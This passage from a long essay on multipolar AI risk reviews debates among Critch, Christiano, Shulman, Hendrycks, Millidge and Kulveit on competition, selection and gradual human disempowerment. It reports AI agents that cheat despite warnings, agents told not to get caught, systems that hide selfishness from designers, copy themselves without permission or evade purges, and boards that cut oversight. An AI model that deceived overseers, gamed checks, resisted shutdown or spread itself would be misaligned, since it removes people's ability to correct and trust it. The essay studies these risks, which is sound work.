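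One reader admired the post enough to assign it to every researcher he mentored, but he found its view of markets too simple, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automated ones. Critch's versions of the story differ in who automates and when, but in all of them automation is profitable and nobody strong enough to stop it acts in time. They therefore show that the outcome doesn't depend much on the order of events, but not that it would still happen if a government were both powerful and alarmed, which Shulman thought was more likely.

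### Would an aligned company let its shareholders starve?

Kosoy's objection was that the software in these stories isn't aligned with its users or owners, so the stories are about ordinary misalignment. Christiano made the same point by imagining an aligned company in the same economy. It would also replace its workers, join the trading network and produce as cheaply as possible, but it would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. His reasoning was roughly this:

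1. Competition rewards companies that produce efficiently and reinvest.
2. A company can do both as a means to whatever its owners want.
3. Competition therefore doesn't require a company to value production for its own sake.
4. If every machine is trying to benefit its owners and the owners still die, something else must have gone wrong, and Critch needs to explain what.

The story's ending is hard to explain on these terms. Machines that can secure electricity for their factories could put the same effort into securing farmland and oxygen for their owners. An aligned chief executive that saw disaster coming would explain the situation to its board and ask for help, because the disaster would defeat its own aims too.

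This is a strong reply to the story as Critch wrote it, since the companies' objectives there are leftovers from training. It is less clear what the reply implies about real companies. Another reader pointed out, much as Alexander had, that raising the value of shares isn't the same as benefiting the people who hold them. A company can pollute the town where its shareholders live, or ruin a competitor they also own. An AI that faithfully served the usual corporate goal of raising share value could do either. Whether it would be misaligned depends on whether its principal is the company or the shareholders.

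Even if every company treated its shareholders as its principals, people who owned no shares would have no claim on the companies. They would depend on taxes or on the shareholders' generosity.

### Boards that give up their meetings

Critch answered Christiano by describing how a company could drift away from what its owners want, with their permission. At first the company's automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, whose corrections keep it closer to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them, even though it may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all the boards keep their meetings, but none of them can arrange this, and antitrust law doesn't help competitors make such agreements.

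Each board gains by cutting oversight, just as each of Alexander's fish farmers gains by switching off his filter. A treaty would help the boards because they all still want the same thing. Critch therefore thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could reach such agreements than by making AI systems easier to align.

Christiano didn't accept that the executive in this story was aligned. He considered it a standard example of misalignment if it keeps the board content from one meeting to the next while moving further from what they really want. He would expect the same behavior without any progress on alignment. An aligned executive, in his view, would keep serving the board between meetings, so canceling some meetings would do much less harm.

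Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work it takes to check and correct an AI system. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that racing companies won't take the time. If correcting it takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training it, the misalignment is severe. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected checks to get much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become uncompetitive.

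### When small errors multiply

Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He thought it unsafe to call a system simply "aligned", because this treats numbers very close to 1 as if they were exactly 1. If we multiply 1 by itself a million times, we still have 1, but with 0.9999 we get

0.9999^1,000,000 = *e*^(1,000,000 × ln 0.9999) ≈ *e*^−100 ≈ 4 × 10^−44

which is zero for all practical purposes. Half is gone after about 6,900 multiplications.

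Errors compound like this only if each step keeps a fraction of what the previous step left. That could happen if each AI designed its own successor and passed on 99.99 percent of its concern for the owner. It could also happen in a series of gambles, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of irreversible disaster. The figure would then be the chance of surviving a million of them. But if a company makes a million separate decisions and each achieves 99.99 percent of what it could have, the company still gets 99.99 percent of the possible total.

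Checks make a large difference even in a chain. Suppose each step keeps 99.99 percent of the alignment left by the one before, and a check restores it completely:

| Steps between checks | Lowest level of alignment reached |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

If the boards met every 100 steps, they would hardly notice a problem. They might reasonably decide to meet every 1,000 steps, and then every 10,000, by which point most of the alignment would be gone before each meeting.

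A system might also correct its own errors. If each step adds an error of 0.01 percent but the system finds and removes 1 percent of its accumulated error at each step, the total settles at about 1 percent. Critch considered a similar idea, a "basin" in which fairly well-aligned systems become better aligned, but he doubted that it was wide. Christiano's definition gives some reason for hope, since a system that is trying to do what its principal wants has a reason to look for its own mistakes.

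The total also depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. A million errors of 0.01 percent in random directions would typically add up to only about 10 percent, because most would cancel. Competition can stop them from canceling if companies keep the errors that save time and fix the ones that waste it. Critch's figure is therefore a reasonable warning about a long line of unsupervised successors under constant pressure, but a poor guide to a company that can review its decisions.

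### Nine parts human values, one part resources

One commenter suggested a case in which nearly aligned systems could do terrible harm without any long chain. Two AI systems each give nine-tenths of their weight to human values and one-tenth to controlling resources. In training, each has learned to play the best response to the other's strategy. They then compete so ruthlessly for resources that they make the Earth uninhabitable.

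This could also happen with more systems, as in an invented example with 100 systems and human welfare starting at 100 points. Each system can take 10 units of resources from the others, but doing so lowers human welfare by 1 point. Each gives its own resources a weight of 0.1 and human welfare a weight of 0.9. It therefore gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 and loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 by taking the resources, so it takes them. Once all 100 have done this, human welfare is at zero. The resources have only moved among the systems, so the systems have gained nothing on average.

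If the weight on resources were 9 percent instead of 10, each system would gain 0.9 and lose 0.91 by taking the resources, so none would take them. A slight improvement in alignment would save everyone, which supports Christiano's view that alignment research helps even in Critch's stories. But with 1,000 systems that each did a tenth as much damage, any system that gave resources a weight of more than about 1 percent would gain by taking them.

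The same thing could happen even if intent alignment were perfect and each AI did exactly what its owner wanted. If each owner cared nine-tenths about humanity and one-tenth about having more than the neighbors, as many fairly decent people might, their AIs would make the same calculation and take the resources unless they could reach an agreement.

The commenter thought AI systems would probably reach an agreement, because an AI that did only what its overseers would approve of wouldn't enter a contest that ruined them. A system too poor at bargaining to avoid mutual destruction would probably also be poor at acquiring resources. Kosoy argued that once people had aligned AI, they could ask it to design more cooperative AI. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought its rivals might do the same. Another reader asked why several automated chief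 executives wouldn't independently propose a treaty to their boards and then approach one another.

### Why would the ruthless side win?

When pressed for a case in which the technology was aligned, Critch described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficiency and power develops within one culture, spreading too gradually for the leaders of either side to call a meeting about it. It makes the first culture more productive, so the other lets a similar subculture develop to keep up. The AI systems obey their owners throughout, but more and more of the owners don't care whether humanity survives.

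This is selection-driven value loss, and better intent alignment wouldn't prevent it. Christiano therefore questioned whether the selection would happen, asking why people who wanted power for its own sake would outgrow people who invested their money to pay for human flourishing later. Based on his savings calculation, he thought the second group could give everyone a good life and fall only slightly behind.

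Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values gave a larger advantage early on. He also thought that decent people who invested to gain influence would often find it easiest to fund the ruthless companies or copy them.

Critch drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with unified values might coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. For example, a laboratory may hold back a discovery to get a better price from the people who need it, and a community that shared everything would avoid that waste. Critch expected the parts of each culture that handled production to cooperate across borders and eventually overwhelm the cultures they came from.

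Christiano replied that the companies in the Production Web don't have unified values, because each wants its own profit. If an American manufacturer gave its methods to Chinese competitors, it would do worse than one that sold them, so selection would work against the sharing Critch described. Critch answered that highly automated companies would be good at finding deals that benefited both sides. They probably would be, but aligned companies could make those deals too. Christiano asked for a concrete example of cooperation that only the production-maximizers could achieve, and Critch didn't supply one in the exchange.

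### Honest advisers and a few strong governments

Shulman's argument began with the governments that could stop a catastrophe. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion. Such governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If AI systems were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming disaster, they would warn the leaders of these governments that they would die along with everyone else.

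A handful of powers could then force a slowdown, because they would be few enough to negotiate and far enough ahead of everyone else to accept a large alignment tax. Shulman thought they would behave as they had with nuclear weapons, which they have avoided using on one another, rather than as they have with the climate, where each country gains little from its own sacrifices. Within each country, AI advisers would help the government detect and suppress any company or product that tried to overthrow it. He concluded that good alignment between each AI and its owner would more or less prevent Critch's scenarios.

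He allowed for some exceptions. If AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could react, a few governments could no longer enforce an agreement. The United States and China might also knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was, and put the chance of a race to the bottom this century at 10 percent or more. In such a race, two or more cultures would steadily give up control over their technology, and make it less safe, until humanity went extinct against its will. He put the chance of a single power or system taking over the world at no more than about 3 percent. Both estimates had fallen considerably over about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such dangers and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

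These figures don't measure how much danger would remain if people solved intent alignment, because Critch was comparing disasters involving several powers with disasters involving one, and misaligned AI could cause either. Shulman himself thought a revolt by software from several companies or countries was a substantial possibility. In one version, somebody releases an unaligned system, which outcompetes the others because it doesn't incur the alignment tax. He thought reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk in any of these cases.

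### A war between loyal machines

Critch's post also contains a story about war. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and everyone dies. It makes no difference whether machines or human officers give the order to retaliate. The underlying process is each side deterring threats with its own threats.

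A commenter adapted this story as a counterexample to Shulman. Leaders on both sides hand military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe are very competent. The systems sincerely try to help. They recommend threats that take effect automatically, explain the plan to the leaders and persuade them in good faith that it is safe. Then something triggers the threats. The war moves too quickly for anyone to intervene, or the leaders decide that their best chance is to keep trusting the systems, and the fighting continues until nothing is left to save.

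All of these machines are intent-aligned by Christiano's definition, which doesn't require skill. Shulman replied that people were unlikely to hand over so much, so irreversibly, to systems so bad at the job. An AI powerful enough to run a war should also be able to forecast its outcome, so the result shouldn't surprise anybody.

The commenter was less sure. Leaders who had seen AI outperform them in many fields might assume it was equally good at strategy, and competition would give them less time to find out. Countries have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The counterexample shows that alignment isn't enough by itself, but the danger seems greatest while AI is impressive in general and still unreliable at strategy, and Shulman had more capable advisers in mind.

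### The points still in dispute

Christiano and Critch agreed on more by the end than they had at the start. Critch wrote that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for his newsletter, thought the story would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either the cooperation failure or the alignment failure. He guessed that an additional technical researcher would do slightly more good working on alignment than on cooperation, but thought each person's own interests mattered more.

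Critch and Christiano still disagreed about what companies would do if left alone. Critch expected companies to work on alignment for commercial reasons, but Christiano answered that the companies in Critch's story try this and fail. Christiano thought customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do good work, so commercial pressure might not produce enough alignment. Critch partly agreed. He expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage, which might be far less reliable than keeping humanity safe would require.

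Later experiments support both of them on this point. The AI agents that Prasad and colleagues tested in 2026 often cheated despite warnings, and usually showed that they recognized the problem. These models had met some commercial standard, since companies had released them, but they didn't reliably follow their users' instructions. In 2026 Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks, which suggests that canceling checks would do the most harm where checking is hardest. None of these experiments shows whether supervision would still be expensive with a system that really was trying to help.

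A calculation from a 2025 discussion of gradual disempowerment illustrates how much the extra time needed for alignment could matter in a race. Two companies start level, except that luck gives one a lead of up to three months over the other, with every value equally likely. One of them pauses for a month to work on alignment, which has a 50 percent chance of success. It now wins only if luck put it more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, so its chance of winning with an aligned AI is 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six. If aligning its AI had required no extra work, its chance would have been one in two. The example assumes that the winner takes everything and that the delay happens only once. A month's delay would matter much less if the loser kept a share of the world, or if the two companies agreed to pause together.

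There is less evidence about how much people would have to give up to preserve human values once aligning AI takes few resources. Christiano thought they would have to give up so little that competition would have almost no effect on values before the end of time. Critch expected them to have to give up a lot by default, because coordinating is difficult. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith listed several ways good values might handicap even people with perfectly aligned AI, but he couldn't say how large any handicap would be.

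Some later writers side with Christiano. One commenter on Kulveit and colleagues doubted that people would gradually lose control if developers could align each AI with their intentions at little extra cost, and credited Kosoy with the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds that the most convincing versions of that danger either depend on misalignment or leave a small group in power. The second outcome would avoid the extinction in Critch's story, but most people would still lose their influence.

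The remaining dispute was about whether AI would help rivals bargain. Critch thought machines faced a different coordination problem from people, and that solving it required new technical methods. Christiano thought the two problems were much alike, and saw more value in helping existing people and institutions coordinate. Shulman expected aligned AI to do the technical work itself once it was smart enough. He thought the bargains people would have to strike earlier, while developing it, were more important.

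Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* identifies some obstacles to such bargains. Two sides often fight because they can't judge each other's strength or trust each other's promises. Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI, partly because people find it hard to measure an AI's capabilities or see how it reasons. The analysis doesn't cover two governments that each have a loyal AI, but such governments could have similar trouble judging each other's systems. They would at least have advisers trying to help them reach a settlement, unlike humans facing a hostile AI.

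Governments may also be less careful than Shulman hoped. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the United States is heading for a race to the bottom in its standards for judging military and security AI, and that this would harm the country's own security. If that is right, some of the powers Shulman relied on to slow a race could be lowering their own standards.

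The number of powers also matters. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which several people or groups each control an obedient superintelligence. None of the solutions proposed in discussion seemed workable to its author, and it then concludes that humanity could perhaps survive if only a few governments had such systems. Shulman's argument has the same limit, because the governments he describes could bargain only while there were few of them and no small company could catch up.

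## 2023 to 2025: would natural selection among AI systems favor selfishness or cooperation?

Shulman's hopes in 2021 depended on AI advisers that would be honest with the governments they served. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gave a reason to expect such advisers to lose out to less honest ones. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition would act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals, and that the systems that spread furthest would tend to be selfish. If so, selection would produce AI that doesn't do what its owners want, which would connect the two routes to a bad future.

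### How selfish systems would spread

The argument starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. None of them requires genes, and they are much the same as the conditions that let cheap care homes take over the second town: variation, inheritance and differential growth.

AI agents will probably meet all three conditions. Companies adapt agents to different jobs, developers build new systems from the code, data and designs of old ones, and customers choose some systems over others. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers, in which Google's Chrome was so successful that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome. AI systems could evolve much faster than animals, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and millions of AI generations could pass in a human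 lifetime.

But languages and musical genres meet the conditions too, so the argument depends on which traits would spread. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behavior spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over a person's job counts, even if it doesn't know what a person is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument more briefly, also counts AIs that help people build smarter and less understandable systems. The definition arguably covers a tractor that replaced farmhands too, so being selfish in this sense is not by itself a reason for alarm.

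Hendrycks's more worrying examples involve breaking rules and avoiding correction. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus break the law when that looks profitable and safe. If it judges those occasions well, its owner grows faster and other companies copy the agent. Or suppose a company has one agent that is easy to switch off and another that half its departments rely on. The second is more likely to be running in five years. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful, because buyers judge by what they can see.

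Intent alignment wouldn't help with the agent told not to get caught, which is faithful to its owner but harms other people. It would help with the agent that only seems useful, which is misaligned and spreads because its owner can't tell. Christiano had worried that training would select for such systems. Hendrycks argues that customers keep selecting for them after release, so a developer can't align a system once and consider the job finished.

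Hendrycks also describes an extreme case, "fitness convergence", in which some agents rewrite their own goals until they value nothing except spreading, and displace all the others. Shulman's point about the Eudaimonians applies here too, since an agent that wanted something else but was willing to postpone it might spread just as fast.

### Selection and copying in one equation

Whether a trait becomes more common depends on how developers copy agents as well as on which agents they copy. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects. Let *z* be how much of a trait an agent has, *w* the number of copies it leaves, *w̄* the average number of copies, and *d* the average difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself. Then

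change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × *d*)/*w̄*

The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. The second term is the effect of any bias in copying, averaged over all the copies.

Suppose 100 AI agents run businesses, and the trait is the percentage of decisions each agent sends to a human for approval. Fifty careful agents send 20 percent and leave one copy each. The other fifty send 10 percent, work faster, and leave three copies each. The originals then retire. The average starts at 15 percent, the covariance is −5, and the average number of copies is 2, so selection lowers the average by 2.5 percentage points. What happens overall depends on what developers do to the copies:

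| Change to each copy | Effect of selection | Effect of copying | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 1 point more oversight | −2.5 | +1 | 13.5% |
| 4 points more oversight | −2.5 | +4 | 16.5% |
| 2 points less oversight | −2.5 | −2 | 10.5% |

So oversight can increase even while selection works against it, provided developers correct each generation enough. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions that rules out this kind of bias. But extra approvals slow an agent down, so a developer who adds them will probably end up with fewer copies of its agents than a rival who doesn't.

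Copying can also be too accurate for evolution to produce much change. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection needs copying that is faithful but not perfect. Complex cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion base pairs of DNA copied, and computers can check their copies too. If every copy in the example were exact, the average would fall by only another 1.5 points in the next generation and could never go below 10 percent, because no agent sends a smaller share of its decisions.

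Exact copying preserves an agent as it was, but this is weak protection in practice because developers change agents on purpose. A company can still try a version that sends only 5 percent of its decisions for approval.

### Wolves or dogs?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. People have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself. If developers also get rid of systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, those traits should become rarer.

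They add that engineers can redesign a system from scratch and companies borrow one another's ideas. AI therefore needn't develop through the small inherited changes that gradually give animals complex instincts.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection and replied that companies under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so it matters little whether we call their choices natural or artificial selection. His reply seems too quick, because an agent that turns on its owner is a bad purchase even in a highly competitive market, as long as the owner can tell. But Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Domestication gives breeders what they want, so it addresses the fear of disobedient AI better than it addresses selection-driven value loss. In the second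 town, the owners control which managers get copied and all the managers are obedient, but the residents still lose their company.

A clever system might hide its selfishness from its designers. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would have to be selfish already to want to hide it, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce selfishness, systems would have to gradually become more selfish over many generations without their designers stopping it.

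That is a good objection to selection as the sole cause, but the two routes could still combine. If training happened to produce one deceptive system, as Christiano feared, and buyers couldn't detect the deception, market competition might then spread it.

The dispute continued in 2026, when Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* called Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, including in software. But Boudry thought AI was much further from such selection than three researchers had claimed in a paper on "evolvable AI". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeders can test only how a system behaves, so they may miss rare failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it.

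Both sides agree that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning it reproduced without human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this ability didn't come from evolution, but say it could let evolution begin.

Once that happened, trying to remove the copies might make the survivors harder to remove. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a comparison with bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is good at hiding and passes this ability to its own copies. Each purge destroys 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only 90 percent of those good at hiding, and all the survivors then multiply at the same rate. After three purges, about half of all copies would be good at hiding.

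Regulators would therefore want to act before AI systems reproduce on their own, but they have no agreed way to tell how close that is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess the whole setup in which an AI agent operates, since a model that can't evolve alone might do so with the right tools.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes using several remedies together because he expects each of them to have flaws. Developers could give an AI a "moral parliament", which simulates delegates for rival moral theories and follows whatever they agree on. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions. Finally, they could inspect the AI's neural network for hidden plans.

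Each of these could put a system at a disadvantage. A conscience that blocks profitable fraud costs the system's owner the profit, so owners have a reason to remove it unless their rivals' systems have one too. Hendrycks therefore also wants governments to approve AI systems much as they approve aircraft, and wants companies and countries to cooperate to reduce the competition. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, or building AIs that can suffer, because rights would make it harder to remove dangerous systems.

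He also suggests an "AI Leviathan", in which many AIs band together against any that tries to seize power. He takes the idea from human groups that gang up on a would-be tyrant. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be a disaster if the AIs joined forces against people. It also depends on AIs being willing to cooperate with one another.

### Kindness as a product of competition

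The researcher Beren Millidge thinks competition might make AI systems willing to cooperate. In a keynote in San Diego in December 2025, he responded to Alexander's fear that competition among AIs would strip away everything except the drive to multiply. He pointed out that plankton have long competed fiercely in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere, yet no single best species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, which preserves variety.

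Humans also evolved under harsh competition, yet we have values, which plankton presumably lack. Bostrom had attributed some of what we enjoy to our being out of evolutionary equilibrium. Millidge attributes much of what is best in us to competition itself, because a group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who don't. Affection keeps allies together, anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Cultures later developed these drives into ideas such as justice and honor. Millidge sees liberalism as a recent example, since it let people with different beliefs work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

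A commenter objected that evolution could have solved the same problems with quite different drives. Even if AIs develop something that works like friendship, we might not recognize it or care about it.

### Would AI systems meet the conditions?

Millidge doesn't claim that competition always makes agents kind. It did so among humans under certain conditions, and AI systems might not meet them.

Cooperation depends on agents having roughly equal power, because a dictator doesn't have to be fair. AIs could differ in ability far more than people do. But an AI that is stronger than any single rival can still be weaker than all of them combined, which gives it a reason to keep allies.

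They also need something to gain from trade. People want many things and value them differently at different times, so they can usually find a bargain. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers have fewer bargains available. But they could merge into one system that pursues both goals in proportion to each AI's bargaining power, which people can't do.

Repeated dealings and reputation matter because they make cheating costly. Suppose an AI earns 3 each round by trading honestly. If it cheats it earns 5 once, after which nobody trades with it and it earns 1 each round alone. If *p* is the chance that each round leads to another, honesty pays when

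3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is at least 50 percent. Here AIs might do better than people, since they could live indefinitely, remember every betrayal and perhaps read one another's thoughts. Millidge notes an odd consequence. If nobody could cheat, AIs would cooperate very well but have little use for anger, honor or the other values that people developed to deal with cheats.

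AIs seem most likely to fail the condition that agents have a limited ability to calculate consequences. People can't work out the consequences of every theft, so they follow a rule against stealing. A sufficiently capable AI could calculate each time whether betrayal would benefit it. It might conclude that betrayal never would, and a society of such AIs might look civilized, but they wouldn't have moral values in the usual sense.

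One commenter thought an AI wouldn't need much intelligence to stop cooperating once cooperation was no longer useful. People often drop habits that stop being useful, as when a child who always asks for lifts grows up and stops asking. Caring about a friend for their own sake is different because it can last after the friend stops being useful. AIs may therefore learn to cooperate through competition without coming to value anyone.

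### Friends with one another

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that even AIs that really cooperated with one another might exclude people. Humans cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer us. If people became similarly unhelpful to AIs, AIs would have no reason to trade favors with us. Animals also help their relatives, but AIs would resemble one another far more than they resembled us, so this tendency would favor other AIs. Groups whose members help one another would also do better without members who slow them down, and people might be among them.

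In the trading example, suppose dealing honestly with humans earns an AI only 1.1 each round, while seizing what they own still earns it 5 once. Honesty is now more profitable only if the chance of another round is at least 97.5 percent. Other AIs could change this by refusing to trade with any AI that robbed humans, but they would need a reason to do so.

AI systems might be generous. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that sharing becomes easier as agents get richer, because each extra resource is worth less to them. A forager with more food than she can use loses little by feeding a neighbor, who may save her life when her luck changes. A wealthy AI could also leave people the Earth while losing little, but it couldn't expect them to save it later. Vallstrom also cites discouraging evidence from the "dictator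 game", in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In these experiments, the share given away fell as the sum grew.

Hendrycks also doubts that greater intelligence would make AIs treat us well. For that to happen, reasoning would have to lead them to moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the AIs would have to act on them. A utilitarian AI might decide, for example, that people take up space and energy that could support many more happy machines.

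Commenters on Millidge's talk raised similar doubts. One pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Another argued that no natural force, including competition, reliably produces goodness. A reply mostly agreed, saying that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, but that cooperation among AIs needn't involve humans. Another commenter answered that this goodness arose among humans of similar power, and that humanity's treatment of other species was not encouraging.

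Millidge tentatively suggests that people connect their brains to computers so that they can take part in an AI society. He also suggests that developers align as many AIs as they can, even if the AIs' values differ somewhat. If most AIs cared about people, they would have good reason to band together against the few that didn't. Intent alignment would then be useful even if some developers failed at it, but only as long as the aligned systems remained strong enough to win, which Hendrycks doubts.

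## 2025 and 2026: gradual disempowerment with obedient AI

Hendrycks expected people to lose influence to selfish AI systems. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose it to obedient ones. They wrote that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people because none of them could run without people. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only when people repeated them. If AI fills these roles better, economies, states and cultures can keep growing whether or not people do well.

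### What the argument assumes about alignment

The paper assumes that AI keeps getting better at human work, but not that AI systems plot together to take power. It often uses "alignment" to describe a whole society, which is well aligned if its institutions serve people's interests. A society can be badly aligned in this sense even if every AI in it is intent-aligned.

Jan Kulveit was more exact about what "aligned" means in a reply to Tom Davidson, a researcher who criticized the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit thought the argument still holds if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He didn't claim that it holds if "aligned" means carrying out what all of humanity would want on reflection.

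He also assumed that most AI systems in institutions would serve the institution. A tax office's AI would work for the tax office, and might not serve the minister nominally in charge, let alone the taxpayers. Much of the later disagreement stems from this assumption, because Davidson usually imagines an AI that works for a particular person.

### Workers and audiences

People influence an economy by working and by buying things. A hospital that needs nurses has to offer terms they will accept, and the nurses' wages give other companies a reason to make what nurses want. If AI can do nursing more cheaply, the hospital has less reason to please nurses, and the nurses have less to spend.

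Kulveit and colleagues expect managers who resist replacing people to lose their positions to managers who don't. That is selection, but people can also lose their jobs without it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of companies that use people, machines or both. In this model, companies that use both may gradually reduce their human share as AI improves, and none of them has to fail. But if every company is already all human or all machine, a small improvement in AI can wipe out all the human companies at once. So disempowerment may not be gradual in every industry.

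Culture has depended on people in a different way, because it has had to keep them productive, and therefore alive. A sect that taught its members to stop farming would have starved, and its teaching would have died out. Once machines did the work, cultures would no longer have to keep people productive. Davidson thought this was one of the paper's best points. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and a company that trains it to hold their attention is using a proxy for giving them something worthwhile.

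### A state that no longer needs its citizens' work

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A hypothetical country illustrates what changes when governments no longer need them. At first, it collects $200 billion a year in taxes, mostly from people's wages and spending. It spends $30 billion a year on schools and clinics, which make workers productive enough to bring in an extra $36 billion in taxes. Later, automated companies do nearly all the work and pay nearly all the tax.

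| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Total revenue** | $200 billion | $1,000 billion |
| **Revenue from people's work and spending** | $160 billion | $20 billion |
| **Cost of schools and clinics** | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| **Extra tax they bring in** | $36 billion | $1 billion |
| **Most a general strike could cost the government** | 80% of revenue | 2% of revenue |

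Before automation, even a government that cared nothing for its citizens would pay for their schools. After automation, the schools cost $29 billion a year more than they bring in, but the country can afford them more easily because they take 3 percent of revenue instead of 15. If voters can still remove the government, they may well get better schools than before.

They have lost their way of putting pressure on a government that ignores them. Strikes no longer do it much harm. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd have sometimes stopped a government, but a robot army with perfect intent alignment would fire if its commander wanted it to. The automated companies, meanwhile, could threaten to leave and take 98 percent of the revenue with them, so ministers have good reason to listen if they ask for lower taxes and fewer schools.

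Selection becomes a factor if a neighboring country closes its schools and spends the money on data centers. That country may grow faster, like the rival in Bostrom's 2004 paper that refuses to subsidize worthwhile lives. But 3 percent of revenue is a small handicap, so selection would probably take a long time to have much effect. Citizens' loss of bargaining power would matter sooner, and it could happen in a country with no rivals. A singleton would not solve this part of the problem, because a world government could also stop needing its citizens.

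States that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the resource curse as the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse democracy, development and civil liberties. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, goes further and claims that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia, whose government shares oil money with its citizens while giving them little say. Norway has remained a democracy with large oil revenues, but it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens' work. Both cases suggest that institutions matter as well as revenue, and *Position* reasonably argues that the tax should be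 in place before governments lose their reason to pass it.

### How the losses reinforce one another

People who lose power in one system might use another to get it back, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be hard because the pressures spread from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and winning over the public, and friendlier laws then make them richer. A government could also use AI to shape what its citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organize.

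The steps in this argument have different causes, and intent alignment affects them differently:

| Step | Main cause | Would intent alignment prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that replace people undercut those that don't | Selection | No |
| Strikes stop hurting companies and governments | Lost bargaining power | No |
| Governments no longer need human soldiers | Lost bargaining power | No, and obedience makes it worse |
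| AI-made entertainment holds attention without doing viewers good | Proxies | Only if the AI works for the viewer |
| Ministries chase growth after it stops helping citizens | Proxies | Only if their principals want something else |
| Groups that hand more decisions to AI get richer, and others adopt their beliefs | Selection | No |

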